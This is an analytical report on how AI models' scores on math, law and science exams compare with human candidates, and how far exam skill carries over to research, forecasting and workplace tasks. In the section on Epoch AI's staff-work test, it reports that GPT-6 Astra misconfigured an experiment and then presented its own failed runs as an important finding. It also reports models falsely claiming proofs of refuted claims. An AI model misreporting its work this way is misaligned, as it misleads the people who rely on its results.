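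The timing is a bigger problem. Both contests took place in February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so the model may have trained on the problems. OpenAI's o1 is the safer comparison because it came out before the contests. It scored 81.7% on AIME 2025, slightly below the top 1%. The models of 2026 are much stronger, but MathArena has stopped testing on contests.

Scores in proof contests are harder to compare because people have to mark the answers. But the two Chinese companies' results at the 2026 IMO had official graders and a time limit, so they can be compared with human scores more reliably than most of the results above.

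### Ranks on part of an exam

A model may rank highly only because the test leaves out the parts it cannot do or does badly. Contestants at the international astronomy olympiad, for instance, earn their medals in three exams, on theory, data analysis and observation. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (2025) tested models on only the first two. The organisers award gold to contestants who score more than 160% of the median, and the study calculated a separate medal threshold for each of the two exams. In the 2022, 2024 and 2025 theory exams, every model would have been in the top 12 of 200 to 300 contestants. These results show ability in astronomy theory, but not how the models would rank across all three exams.

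Law exams show that a model's rank can drop sharply when the format changes. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) used four multiple-choice exams that select Indian law students and judges. They told the models that each wrong answer lost a quarter of a mark, allowed no tools and took one response per question. Averaged over several years of papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were higher than those of the top human scorers on all four exams, by 7.6 to 25.3 marks. Some of those papers were years old, so the model may have seen them before.

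For the written test, Juvekar and colleagues used the exam for advocates who want to file cases at India's Supreme Court. Five qualified advocates compared Gemini's answers with those of the top candidate from 2023, without knowing which were which. All five gave the human a total 9 to 50 marks higher over three papers. The fourth paper, on drafting legal documents, would have widened the gap, but the researchers left it out because an examiner had judged Gemini's trial answer "not evaluable".

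The advocates also disagreed about the human's work, with one giving a script on court procedure 69 marks and another giving the same script 98. To rank a model among human candidates on written answers, the same markers must therefore grade both, or there must be enough markers for their differences to average out.

### What a fair comparison has to report

- **Coverage.** Which parts of the exam the model took, and how the total treats the rest. Arora and colleagues scaled up from 229 marks, and ByteDance gave full marks for a listening section that no model took.
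- **Questions.** Where the text came from, and how the model received the diagrams. Clearer images added 28 marks to Seed1.6-Thinking's Gaokao total.
- **Marking.** The full scheme, including penalties and rounding, and who marked the written answers. Gemini lost credit for entering 0.162 instead of 0.16.
- **Attempts.** How many answers the model gave, how the researchers combined them, and the mark for each run. An average of 336.2 over five runs doesn't show how often Gemini beat 332.
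- **Time and tools.** Kimi K2 Thinking lost most of its marks under a time limit, and Claude used Python on two CSAT questions.
- **Dates.** When the developer finished training the model and when the exam took place. GPT-5 came out six months after the AIME on which it beat the top 1%.
- **Candidates.** Who sat the exam, and how their marks were spread that year. The "more than a million" people whom Gemini supposedly beat had mostly not sat JEE Advanced.

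## Does skill at exams carry over to other work?

Psychologists call it transfer when skill at one task helps with another. For a model that does well in exams, the nearest transfer is to another contest. Research questions in the same subject are further away, because they go beyond any school syllabus and sometimes have no known answer. Paid work, forecasting and judging ideas are further still. Contest results carry over well to similar contests and much less well to paid work. Research mathematics lies in between, and models have improved at it a great deal in a year.

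### From one contest to the next

Balunovic and colleagues checked whether different contests put models in the same order. They used the Spearman correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in two contests. AIME, HMMT and CMIMC (a contest at Carnegie Mellon University) all had correlations above 0.8.

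The correlation between contests is higher when strong and weak models are mixed, since GPT-5 will outscore a model that struggles with algebra on any contest. Among the twelve leading models in MathArena's main results, the formula gives a correlation of only about 0.6 to 0.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, tied for eighth place on AIME with 87.5% but came last on CMIMC with 58.1%.

Models can also keep their order on a new kind of task while their scores change a lot. Balunovic and colleagues gave six models 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a computer program, and let them run code. GPT-5 solved 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.5%, although their averages on the four answer-only contests were 91.3% and 79.5%. From the contest results alone, a reader could have predicted that GPT-5 would do better, but probably not that it would solve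 four times as many problems.

Models can also rank differently on proofs than on final answers. Grok 4 matched GPT-5 on final answers but did far worse on the proofs of the 2025 IMO.

### Questions from new research papers

After its models outgrew contests, MathArena moved to questions from recent research papers. Dekoninck and colleagues describe three benchmarks:

- **ArXivMath** asks for an exact answer. A language model reads the abstracts of new papers, discards about 95% of them, and writes a question from the full text of each suitable paper. After an automatic check, a person reviews the questions. A monthly edition costs about $100 and a day of human work. In August 2026, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem.
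- **BrokenArXiv** asks a model to try to prove a claim that a new paper has refuted. One such claim is that some finite nonabelian group of odd order has a 1 in 17 chance that two randomly chosen elements commute. A model gets no points for claiming a proof, one for quietly proving something else, two for admitting that it could not prove the claim, and three for pointing out that it is false. The marker doesn't have to check any difficult mathematics, because every claimed proof must be wrong.
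- **ArXivLean** asks for a proof in Lean of a new result. A person keeps only results whose proofs could reasonably be written in Lean, since models would otherwise score close to zero.

Models work offline, so they can't look up the paper. The table shows percentage scores from the latest editions:

| Model | Overall | Exact answers | False claims | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.6 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 35.8 |
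| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.3 | 79.8 | 77.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.1 | 83.0 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 54.3 | 45.7 | 58.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 40.5 | 38.3 | 49.7 | – |

A model that always said it had failed to find a proof would get 66.7% on the false claims. Gemini 4 Argon scored well below that, even though it came second on exact answers, so skill at finding answers does not guarantee honesty about failing to find a proof. The ranking on formal proofs is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 solved six more of the 53 questions than GPT-6.1 Sol, which could be luck.

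A year earlier, the best overall score was a little under 20%, from GPT-5. That figure is probably mostly an estimate, because GPT-5 is a year older than the current questions, and Dekoninck and colleagues use a statistical model from the same family as the Rasch model to predict results on questions a model has not tried. Part of the rise may also come from the coding tools that models have had since August. But *IMProofBench* reported a similarly low score in September 2025, when GPT-5 came first among ten models after fully solving 22% of the research-level problems.

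GPT-5 had scored 95% on AIME 2025 but solved about a fifth of the research questions. Models with little room left to improve on AIME have since improved greatly on research.

A language model writes the MathArena questions, so they might suit some models better than others. Dekoninck and colleagues compared scores on ArXivMath with scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose questions come from human experts. The correlation across 28 models was 0.95, so any such advantage is probably small.

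Models have also become more honest about failure, which an exam graded only on final answers would not show. On the 2025 US olympiad, models almost always presented their proofs as complete. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the false claims of August 2026 claimed to have a proof. Of these, 77 identified the claim as false and the other 91 stated that the model could not prove it.

### Unpublished problems and paid referees

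In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their colleagues' research. The contributors have solved the problems but kept the solutions private. Nature described the June 2026 round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Four systems tried ten problems. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) reports that referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The four grades were essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, and rejected. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that at least two expert referees reviewed each of the 39 submissions. The fortieth was missing because of a technical failure.

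Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven problems essentially right, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The ranges reflect solutions whose flaws were on the border between minor and major. Both systems relied on the same ChatGPT model, but the European one could also use other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. Its computing costs were $3,186, about 27 times the $117 for ChatGPT, according to Harvard FAS.

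In one case a system succeeded with a strategy that the problem's contributors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Epoch AI saw something similar at the 2025 IMO, where models did well on a problem with an obvious but long approach.

The referees also found serious faults. Many solutions used other people's ideas without citing them. Others gave plenty of references for routine steps but little detail for the hardest ones, which left the referees to do the most work there. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the team, told Howlett that some wrong answers had cost almost $1,000. An olympiad marker has a known solution and at most a few pages to read. Checking these solutions took specialists two days of intensive work, even though others had already written correct proofs.

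For the next round, in October 2026, the organisers changed the marking so that wrong solutions could score below zero while blanks scored zero. The five systems solved nine, seven, four, three and none of the ten new problems. ProofCouncil came first and GPT-6 Astra second. Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and left five blank, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Three of its five submitted solutions were therefore correct, and the blanks saved referees from reading proofs in which the system had low confidence.

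The rise from six or seven solutions to nine over four months may not reflect progress. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the rounds, because both the problems and the marking changed. With ten problems, two or three more solutions could also be due to chance.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

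On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

Exam candidates know that every question has an answer they are expected to find in the time available. Nobody had that assurance about these two conjectures, so the results refute the idea that models can only solve problems people have already solved.

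Proofs of open conjectures are harder to use than exam marks as a measure of general ability. An exam mark includes the failures, but a proof of one famous conjecture doesn't show how many others the same system tried without success. People also chose the problems, and Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. Neither system had exam-style limits on time or computing power. These results don't show how often a model sold to the public could settle an ordinary open question alone and on a fixed budget. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) studies that question with randomly sampled conjectures instead of the successes that reach the news.

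### Work without a set question

Dekoninck and colleagues also asked four AI agents to find an interesting topic and write a post explaining it for MathArena's blog. Each agent had 48 hours and $500. Sol and Astra, the OpenAI models that do so well on mathematics, wrote long posts about a single problem that were too technical for a general audience to follow. Only Claude Opus wrote a highly relevant post with new insights, and that post still needed editing. One post per agent is too few to rank them, but none of the four could do the whole job without help.

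*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test in machine learning. Models had to invent a training technique that would match one in a recent paper they had not seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. So far, the test compares models with only one human invention, which may have been unusually good.

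Epoch AI then tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models got one attempt and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is still a fail, because an employee's work has to meet all of them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their response limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. On an exam, the setters would have chosen a workable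 limit in advance.

Newer models did no better by the all-or-nothing standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

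"None on any task" sounds worse than it is, for two reasons:

1. Epoch AI removes tasks that models can do. Before the October test, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try. The tasks that remain are the ones that models still fail.
2. Meeting every requirement is much harder than meeting most of them. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each with a probability of 82%, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% it would do so about 1% of the time.

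The second reason doesn't make the work any more usable, because somebody still has to find the requirement the model missed, and that can take an expert. But it means a model could go from no complete successes to many with a fairly small rise in its average score.

Rankings in mathematics don't fully carry over to programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

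### Forecasting and judging research

Predicting scientific advances draws on much of the knowledge that science exams test. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, choose which of four approaches would achieve it, propose their own way to achieve it, and predict when it would appear.

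GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79.2% of the time for advances made after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. But it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always saying no. The methods it proposed itself were often feasible but seldom resembled the one that had worked, scoring 3.3 out of 10 for similarity.

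One would expect a good exam candidate to show this gap between choosing an answer and proposing one. A multiple-choice question offers four options, one of which is guaranteed to be right, but researchers have no such list when they look for a new advance.

The near-random result on whether an advance will happen is harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, which required no foresight. Many questions depend on narrow details, such as which kind of drug will strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing. CUSP's builders made false versions of findings by changing the claims. A model that can't tell a published finding from an altered version may not know the finding, so this part of CUSP measures more than forecasting.

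The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4. Some of this is a selection effect, because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for delays would look too cautious. GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the six models, but it is well behind the leaders of late 2026.

Judging research ideas is a related skill. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The best general models' judgements agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A small model trained on those ratings did up to 27% better, so weak judgement may come partly from a lack of suitable training. Developers can train models on millions of exam questions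 with answer keys, but they have far fewer examples of experts' judgements of ideas.

### Did the exam scores give fair warning?

Models mastered contest answers first, then olympiad proofs, and then solved some research problems. The gold medals of July 2025 were a sign that models would soon do original mathematics, not just a trick with school problems, as critics thought. This is good evidence that exam scores are somewhat informative about ability in research mathematics.

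The rise in exam scores before the research results of 2026 is weaker evidence of carry-over than it seems, because models were improving at nearly everything in that period and scores on almost any hard test would have risen too. A better check is whether the models that did best on an exam also did best at research soon afterwards, and the record on that is mixed. GPT-5 led both on the IMO proofs that MathArena marked in 2025 and on the research benchmark *IMProofBench*. A year later, IMO scores no longer distinguished the leading models. Kimi K3 got full marks in one test of the 2026 problems, level with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro is 26 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol on MathArena's research questions.

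Alternatively, mathematics may always have been the most favourable case. In mathematical research, as in an exam, someone can state the problem exactly and a referee or a program can check the answer, whereas most paid work has neither feature. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, which fits this explanation. Even tests of paid work usually have clearer instructions than the jobs they represent. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* therefore argues that high scores on these tests would mean that people delegate more tasks to AI, not that whole professions are automated.

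If open-ended work is merely harder, models should catch up on it as they did in research mathematics. If it needs something models don't learn from exams and checkable problems, progress should be slower and less even. Epoch AI's two rounds fit either view. Claude Fable's average rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, while GPT Astra's stayed at 65%.
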